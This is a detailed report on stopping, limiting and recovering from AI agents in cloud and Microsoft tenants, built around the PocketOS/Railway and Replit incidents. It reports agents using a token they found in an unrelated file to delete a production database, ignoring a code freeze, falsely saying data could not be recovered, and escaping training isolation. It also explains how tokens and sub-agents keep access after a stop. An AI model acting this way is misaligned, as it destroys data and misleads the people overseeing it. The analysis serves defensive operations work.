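AWS offers no measurements to support its warning about rubber-stamping, but some of the best data on the problem come from coding. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with agents that other developers had built on its models. Fairly new users of Claude Code let it run every action without asking in roughly 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. So people do tire of approving every action, or at least stop thinking it worthwhile.

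However, the same study found that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work in response to a user's message. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users were still supervising, but had switched from approving each step to watching and intervening when something looked wrong. That seems plausible, although the figures can't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

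Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully or rubber-stamped them. If seven of 100 requests are harmful, a reviewer who rejects exactly those seven approves 93%, but so does one who rejects seven at random and catches an average of only 0.5 harmful requests. To distinguish the two, someone would have to know which requests were harmful, for example by planting a few deliberately wrong proposals and counting how many were approved.

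These findings apply only partly to cloud operations. A programmer usually sits in front of the agent, can read the code it has just changed and can often restore the previous version. An engineer on call may be asleep, and an error reaches customers straight away, so watching and interrupting the agent is a much weaker substitute for approval at night. But an operations agent may need to ask less often. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults for an AWS team, where 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. If such an agent asks for approval only for the rest, a person sees about 31 requests per thousand calls. Careful review is realistic at that rate, and most of the benefit of grading actions by risk comes from simply separating reads from writes.

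Microsoft suggests that tenants start in Review mode, observe the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous. This is sensible if reviewers consider each proposal carefully, but if they approve out of habit, an unbroken run of approvals is little evidence that the agent is reliable. The tenant would then be giving the agent more freedom because its own reviewers weren't paying attention. A better test is whether the approved repairs worked and whether the fault came back.

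### Letting the agent act at night

The main argument for Autonomous mode is that it saves time. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent that Somarouthu described delivered a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call only had to decide what to do next. Western Governors University, an online university quoted by AWS, resolved one disruption with DevOps Agent in 28 minutes instead of an estimated two hours. Both accounts come from AWS and a satisfied customer, so they probably show the product at its best. Still, when a diagnosis takes only a quarter of an hour, waking a person and waiting for them to read it can take up much of the remaining outage. Wheatley (2026) reported in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that many users feel such waiting defeats the purpose of automation.

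The usual rule is to let the agent act without approval only where its actions can be reversed. This is a good rule, but applying it takes care. A restart can't strictly be reversed, because it cuts off requests in progress and loses any unsaved data in memory. It may still be acceptable for a service that stores nothing in memory and restarts quickly. Adding servers is easy to reverse, though the customer still pays for the time they ran. Changing a setting is reversible if the agent recorded the old value and nothing else depends on the new one.

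Azure SRE Agent may not run deletion commands, so if it creates a resource or grants someone access, a person has to undo the change. A tenant that allows autonomous repairs on Azure should probably limit them to changes that can be reversed without a deletion, such as adjusting capacity, and keep creation in Review. It should also cap the number of attempts, since a service that needs three restarts in one night has a problem that restarting won't solve. Researchers have built Stratus, an experimental system for cloud repair that can undo its own failed attempts.

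AWS is trying another way to avoid the wait for approval. On 1 December 2026 it released a preview of Greenlight, a service that uses mathematical logic to prove that a tenant's agents can't break the rules the tenant has set for them. According to Wheatley, a proof replaces repeated tests of individual situations, which could never cover everything an agent might encounter. This would suit firm limits, such as never touching the payments database, but it can't establish that a permitted action is the right one. If the rules allow restarts, an agent that misdiagnoses the fault can still restart the wrong service.

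## Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Agent 365: stopping an agent across a tenant

Approval steps and fixed rules limit what an agent may do, but an agent can still go wrong within those limits, and then someone has to stop it. In a large company, that person first has to find the agent, which may be one of hundreds that different departments and vendors have set up. The administrator who takes the complaint may know only that files are disappearing.

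Microsoft Entra ID signs people and programs in to a Microsoft tenant, and its Agent ID feature gives each agent its own identity, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. Agent 365, which Microsoft (2026) made generally available on 1 May, is an inventory of a tenant's agents that lets administrators block or remove them. In broad terms, an administrator uses Entra to stop an agent from signing in and Agent 365 to stop employees from using it. Work already under way may continue after either step.

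### Finding the agent

Entra creates every agent identity from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and each identity has its own permissions, according to the security firm Compass Security (2026). A company could have one blueprint for its file-moving agents and use it to create ten identities, one for each department. The blueprint's page lists these identities and links to the logs. It also lists the owners, who handle technical administration, and the sponsors, who according to Microsoft are accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions about its lifecycle.

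Microsoft moved the agent inventory from Entra to Agent 365 on 1 May 2026, as Topedia's *Agent Registry is moving from Microsoft Entra to Agent 365* (2026) describes. The Agent 365 overview shows the last 30 days of activity and flags agents that have no owner. Microsoft warned administrators in *MC1297981* (2026) that, because of the move, agents registered through the old interface would stop working unless someone re-registered them by 15 June.

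Some agents don't have an agent identity. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that agents built with earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, two Microsoft tools for building agents, may be in the tenant as ordinary applications. Microsoft began migrating the Copilot Studio agents automatically in September 2026, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. Agents on employees' own computers are harder to find. Agent 365's coverage of these agents started with OpenClaw on Windows devices, where administrators can block the common ways of running it.

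An administrator who knows about the damage but not which agent caused it has to work backwards through the logs. Entra's audit log has a field called agentType, and any value other than "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. The activity log for Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change Microsoft 365 data, is less helpful because it records agents as applications, or as users if they have user accounts. Microsoft tells administrators to match its entries with the sign-in logs to identify the agents. Administrators would do well to write that search before an incident.

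### Disabling, blocking and holding

An administrator can select one or more agent identities in Entra and press "Disable". Entra then stops issuing new tokens to them but keeps the identities and their records. Disabling a blueprint does the same to every identity made from it. The underlying command sets the accountEnabled field to false. Rencore, which sells software for managing Microsoft tenants, calls the blueprint version a "kill switch".

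A vendor may use one blueprint for agents in many customers' tenants. If someone disables it in all tenants, a customer's agent can fail because of an incident elsewhere. Microsoft can also disable a blueprint. A customer that wants to stop the agent only in its own tenant should disable the local copy, which Microsoft calls the blueprint principal.

Sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can re-enable it, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026). This seems right, because the sponsor may be the first to notice a problem, and an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a premature restart.

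An administrator can stop all agents at once with Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules. Microsoft provides three policies for this. One blocks agents that sign in as themselves, another blocks agents that have user accounts, and the third blocks people from signing in to agents, which also stops agents from acting on those people's behalf. Microsoft describes the three together as a temporary, reversible hold on the whole tenant. Applying only the first would not stop any agent that works with an employee's access, because Entra treats the employee as the one signing in.

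An administrator who followed Microsoft's instructions exactly in an emergency would stop no agents, because the steps for each policy finish by setting it to "Report-only", which records the policy's likely effect without blocking anything. That setting is useful for a rehearsal. Some Microsoft products may also respond to a missing agent identity by switching to an ordinary application identity, which lacks the tracking and controls designed for agents. After imposing a hold, an administrator should therefore check the sign-in log for applications as well as agents.

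The effect of "Block" in Agent 365 depends on where the agent was built. Microsoft says that blocking an agent built in Copilot Studio affects Copilot and other products such as Outlook and Teams. Blocking one built in SharePoint or Foundry affects only Copilot Chat, so the agent may keep running elsewhere.

For agents that run on Azure infrastructure, Microsoft advises administrators to "always prefer Stop over Delete", because a stop is reversible. An AI Administrator, the role that manages agents, may not have the access to stop an agent. In that case, they have to ask the agent's owner first, or a Global Administrator if they can't reach the owner. At night, this could take longer than any of the technical delays.

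### Following a stop order

Suppose an agent is moving a company's files from an old site to a new one. It copies each file, deletes the original and records the move in a project tracker that another company runs. It takes 12 actions a minute. At 14:00 an employee reports that the copies are empty, and at 14:12 an administrator finds the agent's identity and disables it.

Entra will refuse the agent's next request for a token, but the agent already has one. Microsoft's instructions for disabling an identity describe how Entra refuses new tokens but give no time limit for old ones. A stateless service accepts an old token until it expires. If the file service is stateless and Entra issued the token at 13:50 with a common lifetime of one hour, the agent can keep using it there until 14:50.

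| Time | Event | Actions since 14:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | An employee reports empty copies | 0 |
| 14:12 | The administrator disables the identity | 144 |
| 14:50 | The token for the file service expires | 600 |
| After 14:50 | The agent can still update the project tracker | No fixed limit |

The number of actions after the first alert is

N = r × (d + p)

where r is the number of actions per minute, d is the number of minutes before someone disables the agent, and p is the number of minutes its access lasts after that. Here N is 12 × (12 + 38), or 600. With hour-long tokens, p averages 30 minutes if the administrator acts at a random moment, and it can be as long as 60. An agent often holds a separate token for each service, and then the last one to expire determines p.

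If the file service instead checked every five minutes whether the identity was still active, p would be at most five and N at most 204. About 70% of those actions would happen while the administrator was still looking for the agent, so a better inventory would help most. With the stateless service, three-quarters of the actions happen after the administrator has disabled the agent, so a faster search would help much less.

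Disabling the identity doesn't end the agent's program or cancel requests that other systems have already accepted. If the file service accepted a bulk copy at 14:11, it will probably finish the job, because it checked the token when the request arrived. If the agent has scheduled 200 emails for 16:00, the mail system may well send them without any further action by the agent. Someone has to cancel such jobs in the system that holds them.

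A sub-agent with its own identity can keep obtaining new tokens after the administrator disables its parent, so its access doesn't run out at 14:50. If the two agents share a blueprint, disabling it stops both. A sub-agent from another vendor will have a different blueprint, which the administrator has to find separately.

Entra also has no control over keys that other companies issue. The agent's key to the project tracker works until it expires or someone revokes it in the tracker. Some outside keys can do worse damage than wrong entries in a tracker. A single token with too many permissions was enough to cause PocketOS's loss on Railway. A tenant should keep a list of each agent's outside keys, with instructions for revoking them.

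Finally, an agent may have given access to others. Compass Security found that Entra bars agents from its most powerful roles, such as Global Administrator, but allows some privileged ones, including Windows 365 Administrator, which can manage security groups. If an agent with that role adds a person or program to a group, disabling the agent doesn't remove the new member.

### Pausing, ending and disabling

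Ending a session stops the agent's current run but doesn't change its identity or permissions, so a schedule or another employee could start a new run a minute later. The run's working notes may also be lost. If the file-moving agent had copied a file but not yet deleted the original, the next run might copy it again, leaving the company with duplicates, which are a much smaller problem than missing files.

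Disabling the identity should allow a cleaner resumption, because the agent gets the same identity back when an administrator re-enables it. But if nobody ended the session, the program may have kept retrying overnight and getting errors. Once it regains access, it could continue yesterday's plan even though people have since moved or edited the files. The administrator should end the old session before re-enabling the identity, then give the new session a list of the files the agent had finished.

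Removing permissions is more selective. An administrator could take away the right to delete files but leave the right to read them, so the agent could still help list what it had moved. To resume the job, someone has to restore exactly the permissions the agent had before, which is easy to get wrong without a record. If the token lists the permissions, the agent also keeps the removed ones until the token expires.

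Blocking a single tool is the easiest measure to undo, but it can do harm when a job has several steps. An administrator might block the copying tool because it produces empty files, while the agent might keep deleting the originals. If the administrator also blocks the deletion tool, an agent that can run general commands may still be able to use them to delete files.

Deleting an agent isn't a way to pause it, although the portals put the delete button near the other controls. In Entra, deleting a blueprint also removes the identities made from it, and Microsoft allows 30 days to reverse this. In Agent 365, deleting an agent made with Agent Builder is irreversible and destroys its associated files, which may include evidence an investigator needs. The deletion can take up to 24 hours to reach everyone, but users can't interact with the agent in the meantime.

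Entra can also disable unused agents under a policy that is in preview and that an administrator has to switch on. Entra notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. As with rarely used indexes, the policy could remove something that a company needs only once a year. But it is much safer here, because the owner can re-enable the agent and Entra waits a full year after disabling the identity before deleting it.

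### GitHub: policies and sessions

GitHub, where companies store and review source code, organises its controls around policies and sessions. GitHub's *Agent management for enterprises* describes how a company sets the rules for Copilot cloud agent, which writes and edits code on request. The company chooses one of four policy states, including on everywhere, off everywhere and on only for selected organisations within the company. Those organisations can't override the choice.

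A company can select organisations by a label, such as a compliance tier, but GitHub checks the label only when someone configures the policy. If a team later starts to handle medical records and the company changes the label on the team's organisation, the agent stays on until somebody updates the policy. Switching off the cloud agent doesn't switch off agent mode in developers' own code editors, which has a separate setting.

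Administrators can see agent sessions from the last 24 hours, and an audit log records agent events in detail. To find out on Monday morning what an agent did on Friday, an administrator needs the audit log. GitHub describes the policy as a control on who can use the agent, but doesn't say there whether changing it ends a running session.

Stopping an agent partway through a GitHub session may do less harm than stopping it partway through a file move. The agent's tasks on GitHub include creating and editing pull requests, which are proposed changes that people can review before accepting. If the agent stops halfway through one, a developer can close it, leaving the main copy of the code unchanged.

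### What providers promise about stopping

Providers have also made promises about stopping AI systems, but these don't give a tenant a faster way to stop an agent. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft published in September 2026, requires models to accept shutdown. It is meant to guide model development from 2027, as Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. A model that obeys an order to stop would help a tenant because it could stop at 14:12 even though its token works until 14:50. It might also leave a list of unfinished work. But an administrator also needs controls that work when the model has misunderstood the order or an attacker has manipulated the model.

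OpenAI has built a switch that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the switch, which halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the system checks whether a job still has permission each time it asks a model for more output, and refuses if someone has stopped the job. The delay comes from stored results of earlier checks, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room itself fails, the jobs stop too.

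At 12 actions a minute, an agent can take seven more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 456 after the administrator disabled the file-moving agent. Control Room is faster partly because it cuts off the model output that an agent needs to choose its next action. An agent with a disabled identity can keep choosing actions and trying them on any service that still accepts its credentials. However, Control Room may not stop a script that the agent has already started.

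However, Control Room is OpenAI's switch for its own research, so a tenant that runs an agent on an OpenAI model can't use it. OpenAI has separate arrangements for taking down the models it serves to customers, but a tenant needs to stop one agent without shutting down a model that other customers use.

A fast switch also doesn't help until someone decides to use it. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job. An agent taking 12 actions a minute would take 1,800 in those two and a half hours. Industry frameworks recommend how quickly people should intervene, but these recommendations can't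 shorten the time a token keeps working.

A tenant needs a tested stopping time from its provider, measured from the click on "Disable" to the agent's last successful action. OpenAI's 35-second figure applies to a different system, and Microsoft's 24-hour figure is how long a deletion can take to reach all users. Useful test results would list each service separately and include the slowest time as well as the average, because an agent with several tokens can keep acting until the slowest service rejects it.

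A tenant can measure how long it takes to stop an agent. It could create a harmless agent that writes the time to a test file every second through each service it uses, then disable the agent and see when each file stops growing. The test should include a sub-agent, a scheduled job and a key to an outside service. The tenant should also run the test with the on-call administrator, starting from only a vague complaint, because finding the agent may take longer than stopping it.

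## PocketOS and Railway: a deletion with no undo through the API

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its main database on Railway, a cloud platform. On Friday 24 April 2026, PocketOS's own AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database. The deletion took a single command and nine seconds, so even an instant stop button would have been too slow.

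PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the company's side on X in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He published the post on 25 April, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, though several outlets give that as the date of the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

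### Nine seconds

The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before customers see them. It ran into mismatched login credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume. It needed a token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to send a "volumeDelete" command, with a volume's ID, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. That volume held the live production database that customers depended on.

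Crane doesn't mention Cursor asking anyone to approve the command. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can give a plausible explanation of a past action that has little to do with the cause.

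The agent also quoted a rule it had broken, which told it never to run destructive "git" commands unless the user asked. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule as quoted didn't strictly cover cloud storage. Crane's conclusion doesn't depend on whether the rule applied, because he argues that instructions to a model are only advice and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

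### Two ways to delete the same volume

Before the incident, when a tenant deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway's web page for managing projects, Railway waited 48 hours before destroying the data and emailed a link for restoring it. If a program called volumeDelete, Railway destroyed the volume at once. The dashboard runs on the same API, according to Railway's *Public API*, but a Railway employee explained to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that only the dashboard's deletions went through a path with a grace period.

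Railway warned developers in *Manage Volumes with the Public API* that the command would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". But a tenant who had seen the 48-hour window in the dashboard had little reason to expect the API to follow a different rule, and an agent may never open the documentation.

On 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's loss, another customer reported deleting the wrong one of two conflicting volumes through the API, and asked for any copy that Railway might still have (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the API "bypasses this safeguard". Yet when Crane reported his loss, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, answered that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", although Railway had documented this API behaviour.

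Abdelwahab defends the old design on the grounds that automated scripts rely on Railway to run their commands once they authenticate. That is a fair argument against a confirmation step, which an unattended script couldn't answer. It is a weaker argument against a waiting period, because most scripts that delete a volume don't need Railway to erase the disk immediately.

### Where the two accounts differ

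| Disputed point | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Token scope | Nobody can limit a token by operation, environment or resource | Narrower tokens existed, but this one covered the whole account |
| Choosing a token | Railway gave no warning that the token could delete volumes | The process didn't make the right choice obvious |
| Backups | Railway stored them in the volume, so they went with it | A cascading delete made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps off-site disaster backups |

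Each side is partly right about tokens. Railway offered account tokens, which can access everything the user can, as well as tokens for one workspace (a team's shared area) and for one environment in one project. Railway's *Public API Reference* shows that environment tokens existed before the incident, so Crane was wrong that nobody could limit a token by environment. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the production volume.

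But Crane needed a token for managing the domains of live services, not one for staging, and Railway had no token limited to domains. His narrowest option was probably a token for the production environment, which could presumably delete volumes there too. Following Railway's advice to choose a narrow token would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but perhaps not the database it lost.

Other providers divide permissions by type of resource. Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes a deletion that is just as irreversible, but the token needs permission to read and write volumes, so a token made only for domains would fail. Railway hadn't closed this gap by August 2026, when a forum member told dimau in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* that Railway had no read-only tokens.

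Railway's customers had also struggled to pick the right token. Months before the incident, jjao wrote in *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working* that it was "slightly unintuitive" for a blank workspace field to produce an account-wide token. Before that, a forum user called pascal had assumed from the names of two settings that the narrower project tokens wouldn't work with the API at all. Abdelwahab concedes that "the path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the job required.

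The dispute over backups is harder to settle. Crane inferred where the backups were from Railway's warning that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Tenants can't check this, because Railway won't disclose how it stores backups, as char-perc learned after asking repeatedly in July 2026 (*Backup security / reliability*). Abdelwahab's version suggests a fault in what the dashboard displayed. But he also reports that Railway has since begun delaying the deletion of backups, which implies that the command had deleted them or marked them for deletion. A Railway employee likewise told document8n, in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that the company was separating backups from volumes "so a deletion can't take them with it".

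PocketOS couldn't restore the backups, so it made little practical difference to the company whether they were gone or only looked gone. About a year earlier, tlonny had raised this danger in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, worrying about accidentally wiping a production volume and finding the backups gone too. Better designs were available. The OpenStack command shown in Virtuozzo's *Deleting volumes* removes a volume's snapshots only if the caller asks for that. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a storage service that keeps backups separate from the volume, so they remain usable after the volume is deleted.

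### Three days without the data

Crane alerted Cooper publicly on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS resumed service from a three-month-old backup.

By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and Stripe payment records. PocketOS's newest customers had no accounts in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them.

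On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, in Computing, reports that the wait was two days. Abdelwahab states that the customer got everything back, but does not say which copy Railway used. Even after a complete recovery, PocketOS would have had to merge the recovered database with whatever its customers had entered into the old copy over the weekend.

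Tenants can't count on Railway's off-site disaster backups. Railway keeps them for events such as hardware failures and natural disasters, and its documentation describes no way for tenants to restore from them themselves. When antjanlaban asked for one of these backups, Railway said the loss was permanent. PocketOS's different outcome may have had a technical reason, but PocketOS also had a post that was spreading across the internet.

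### Replaying the deletion with the repairs in place

Within days, Railway changed volumeDelete so that it also waits 48 hours, and announced the fix in *Changelog #0288*. If the agent had sent the same command a week later, PocketOS's database would probably still have gone offline, because Railway freezes a volume that is waiting for deletion. But Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so he could have cancelled the deletion using the link in his email and perhaps had the service running again within the hour. This fix would have made by far the biggest difference. It also applies automatically, whereas a tenant has to set up the AWS Recycle Bin in advance.

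However, a 48-hour window is short. The agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, so the window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. Crane's customers work on Saturdays and would have complained in time, but an accounting firm might not have noticed until Monday morning, after the data was gone. AWS lets tenants keep a deleted volume for up to seven days.

The undo is also easy to miss. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a user who, in July 2026, saw that a deleted volume was still listed and tried to reattach it to a service. Railway's software reported success, but the volume stayed frozen and the user lost the data, which came from a development system. Only the link that Railway emails to workspace administrators would have restored it. If that email goes to a former employee's address, the waiting period doesn't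 help the tenant.

A call to volumeDelete returns "true" without mentioning the delay, and the volume remains in the list. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon therefore concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it by different methods. An agent could make the same mistake and might then try something more drastic, such as wiping the disk. Railway could prevent much of this by returning the date of the permanent deletion.

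The delay that Railway added for backups would have given Crane another way to recover his data if he had missed the email. But Railway's *Backups* still warned on 4 December 2026 that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, Railway's guide to protecting a common type of database, adds that only off-site exports survive the deletion of a volume or project. Either Railway hasn't finished separating the backups or it hasn't updated its advice, so tenants should plan as if the backups will be lost with the volume.

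Railway already had a system called staged changes, but it did not stop the deletion because the PocketOS agent sent its command straight to the API. In this system, changes to a project wait in a list that shows the old and new values. The user can discard any of them, and most take effect only when someone presses "Deploy". Networking changes are an exception and apply at once, according to Railway's *Staged Changes*. Abdelwahab acknowledges that the agent "just skipped past" the safeguards Railway had built.

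Railway now prefers agents to connect through its server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI tools to other services. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent receives short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that this setup makes it impossible for an agent "to go rogue" is too strong. The server also wouldn't have prevented this deletion. Railway was already promoting it the day before, but PocketOS's agent used an old token from a file, and that token would have worked even if PocketOS had connected Cursor to the MCP server.

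So somebody has to find and remove the old tokens. Until November 2026, only the person who created a workspace token could see or revoke it. Railway then gave administrators a list of all workspace tokens (*Changelog #0315*, 2026). But the list doesn't appear to include account tokens, the kind PocketOS's agent found. Shortly before adding the list, Railway had invalidated every user session and token, including forgotten ones, after a security breach in October (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026).

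Many of Railway's protections still depend on how a command is sent. Its command-line tool asks for confirmation before deleting a volume, but adding "--yes" skips this step. According to Railway, the tool refuses to delete individual files inside a volume when an AI agent runs it, though the instructions for deleting a whole volume include no such refusal. Administrators can set workspace-wide "Guardrails", but these cover public networking and deployment sources, not deletion. Railway's limits on who can access a project, however, apply equally in the dashboard, the API, the command line and its own agent. The new 48-hour delay also applies across all of these, so it would have helped when the other safeguards would not.

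### Railway's own agent

PocketOS chose and ran the agent that deleted its database. Railway supplies its own agent, which customers can talk to in the dashboard. Railway (2026) introduced it for early testing in February and told users that the agent would stage changes for them to review. Railway's *Changelog #0287* (2026), dated the day of PocketOS's loss, announced the agent for every workspace. The agent can do what the user can do across an entire project. Abdelwahab states that it stages all destructive operations for review.

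One customer's account contradicts that. Around March 2026, johanstivenrengifo wrote in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that the agent, when asked to analyse a connection error, deleted the Postgres database and its disk, then set up a new database with an empty disk. The old disk held about 400 megabytes of backups of a production database. The account is unconfirmed and dates from the testing period, and Railway didn't answer it in the thread. The agent may have staged the changes, and the user may have pressed "Deploy" without realising that they included the disk. That would be consistent with Railway's statement, but it would mean that the review had failed.

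A second complaint, from June, describes an agent that skipped the review. According to murphycrews (2026), in *Incident Report*, the agent was helping with a service that kept failing to deploy. It could see that the storage credentials were set but couldn't read their values, and it concluded that no storage existed. It created an empty storage area, replaced the credentials and deployed the result without asking. When the user pointed out the mistake, the agent had no history to restore the old values from, so it asked the user for them.

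Railway may not count replacing a setting as a destructive operation, since nothing disappears from the project. But an overwritten password can be harder to get back than a deleted volume, which at least has a waiting period. *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (alfer-svg, 2026) describes a stricter review in August. After the agent staged a volume's removal, the user had to press "Deploy" and then type a name into a dialog headed "Destructive Changes". Railway would do well to require a similar confirmation when its agent overwrites a credential that the agent can't read.

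### What a waiting period doesn't cover

A waiting period is a nuisance when a tenant wants data gone immediately, for example because an employee uploaded medical records to the wrong database or a former customer asked for the erasure of personal data. Railway told alfer-svg that nobody, including its own staff, can shorten the 48 hours. That delay will often be acceptable, but a tenant shouldn't promise immediate erasure. The off-site disaster backups are a bigger problem because Abdelwahab doesn't say how long Railway keeps them. These copies protect customers from an agent's mistaken deletions, but they also make it harder to confirm that deleted data no longer exist.

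Deleted data also take up space until they are permanently erased. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a user of Railway's free plan who removed a service and then couldn't install a replacement, because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit. The cost is small for an ordinary customer. Meirelon's 116-megabyte volume cost about two cents a month. But if an agent that creates and discards test databases all day deletes 500 gigabytes a day, about 1,000 gigabytes are awaiting erasure at any moment, which at Meirelon's rate would cost very roughly $170 a month. That is still cheap compared with losing a production database, but a tenant could reasonably want a shorter wait for test data than for live data.

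The more serious gap is that soft delete protects only against deletion. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help in *Production Data Loss* after accidentally replacing a database volume. Railway replied that a deleted volume could be restored within 48 hours, but that if the user had wiped it there was "no path forward". Wiping empties a volume but leaves it in place, so there is no deletion to cancel. An agent clearing out a test database could easily choose either command.

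An agent with the database's own password can destroy data without deleting the volume. It can delete every booking through an ordinary query, or change every customer's address to the same street, and Railway will keep storing the damaged data as normal. For such cases, Railway offers point-in-time recovery, which continuously archives a log of changes to a database. A tenant can pick any moment in roughly the last four weeks, and Railway rebuilds the database as it was then. The tenant has to turn this on beforehand and can't restore the database to a time before the first full copy made after that.

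An independent export protects against more of these failures than any single feature on Railway. When another forum user suggested one, document8n understandably objected to setting up a second provider to back up the first. A Railway employee later advised keeping an off-site copy anyway. A nightly export to another company would have reduced the gap in PocketOS's data that Saturday from three months to a day at most. The password for the export has to be stored where the agent can't find it, because an agent that searches for a token can also find a password.

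Railway's point-in-time recovery builds the recovered database next to the damaged one, which keeps running, so the tenant can compare the two and copy back only the affected rows. If an agent had altered PocketOS's bookings on Friday afternoon, Crane could have repaired those and kept the bookings customers made on Saturday. Replacing the whole database with an earlier snapshot, the usual remedy after an agent's mistake, would have erased Saturday's bookings.

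## Replit and Rubrik: restoring data from snapshots after an agent's mistake

A tenant can compare a damaged database with an earlier copy only if they know the copy exists. In July 2025, an AI agent deleted Jason Lemkin's live database and told him a rollback was impossible. The agent was wrong, and Lemkin got his data back.

Lemkin, founder of the entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application on Replit, a platform where an AI agent writes software from users' descriptions. Replit supplied the agent and kept the saved versions of Lemkin's project, so he depended on one company for both the agent and the means of repairing its damage.

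### A deletion that the agent called permanent

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. But the freeze was only an instruction he had typed, and the agent could still reach the live database. According to Audience Intelligence's *Twelve days into the experiment*, the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, but on 18 July he wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduced. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, instead credited checkpoints, Replit's saved versions of a project. Purvis told IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said the data could not be restored.

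NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes without risking live code. According to Purvis, the agent now searches Replit's documentation to give users more accurate information about recovery.

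Separating the databases is the most valuable of these changes because it protects live data even if the agent ignores an instruction. The documentation search makes a false answer less likely, but a user who asks the agent about recovery still has to trust the reply.

The technology news site The Stack called the affair a storm in a teacup and suggested that Lemkin hadn't read the manual, since Masad confirmed that Replit offered a "one-click restore". Lemkin could have checked, but Replit built the agent for people who would rather ask than read a manual, so the agent's wrong answer is much like one from Replit's own help desk.

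A tenant therefore needs a list of available restore points that doesn't depend on what the agent reports. The list should show how long each restore point lasts, who can delete it and how to restore data from it. A person should get the list directly from the storage system, keep it where the agent can't edit it, and test a restoration before an emergency. If an agent makes the opposite mistake to the one Lemkin met and wrongly reports that it has restored everything, the harm could be greater, because the tenant may stop looking while the good copies expire. Counting the records before and after would catch the most obvious cases.

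### How a database returns to an earlier moment

A snapshot doesn't usually require a full copy of the data. Many storage systems divide a disk into small blocks and preserve the old version of a block only when a program changes it, so an hourly snapshot of a large database can take up little space. But such a snapshot may share its unchanged blocks with the live disk, so a failure of the underlying storage can destroy both.

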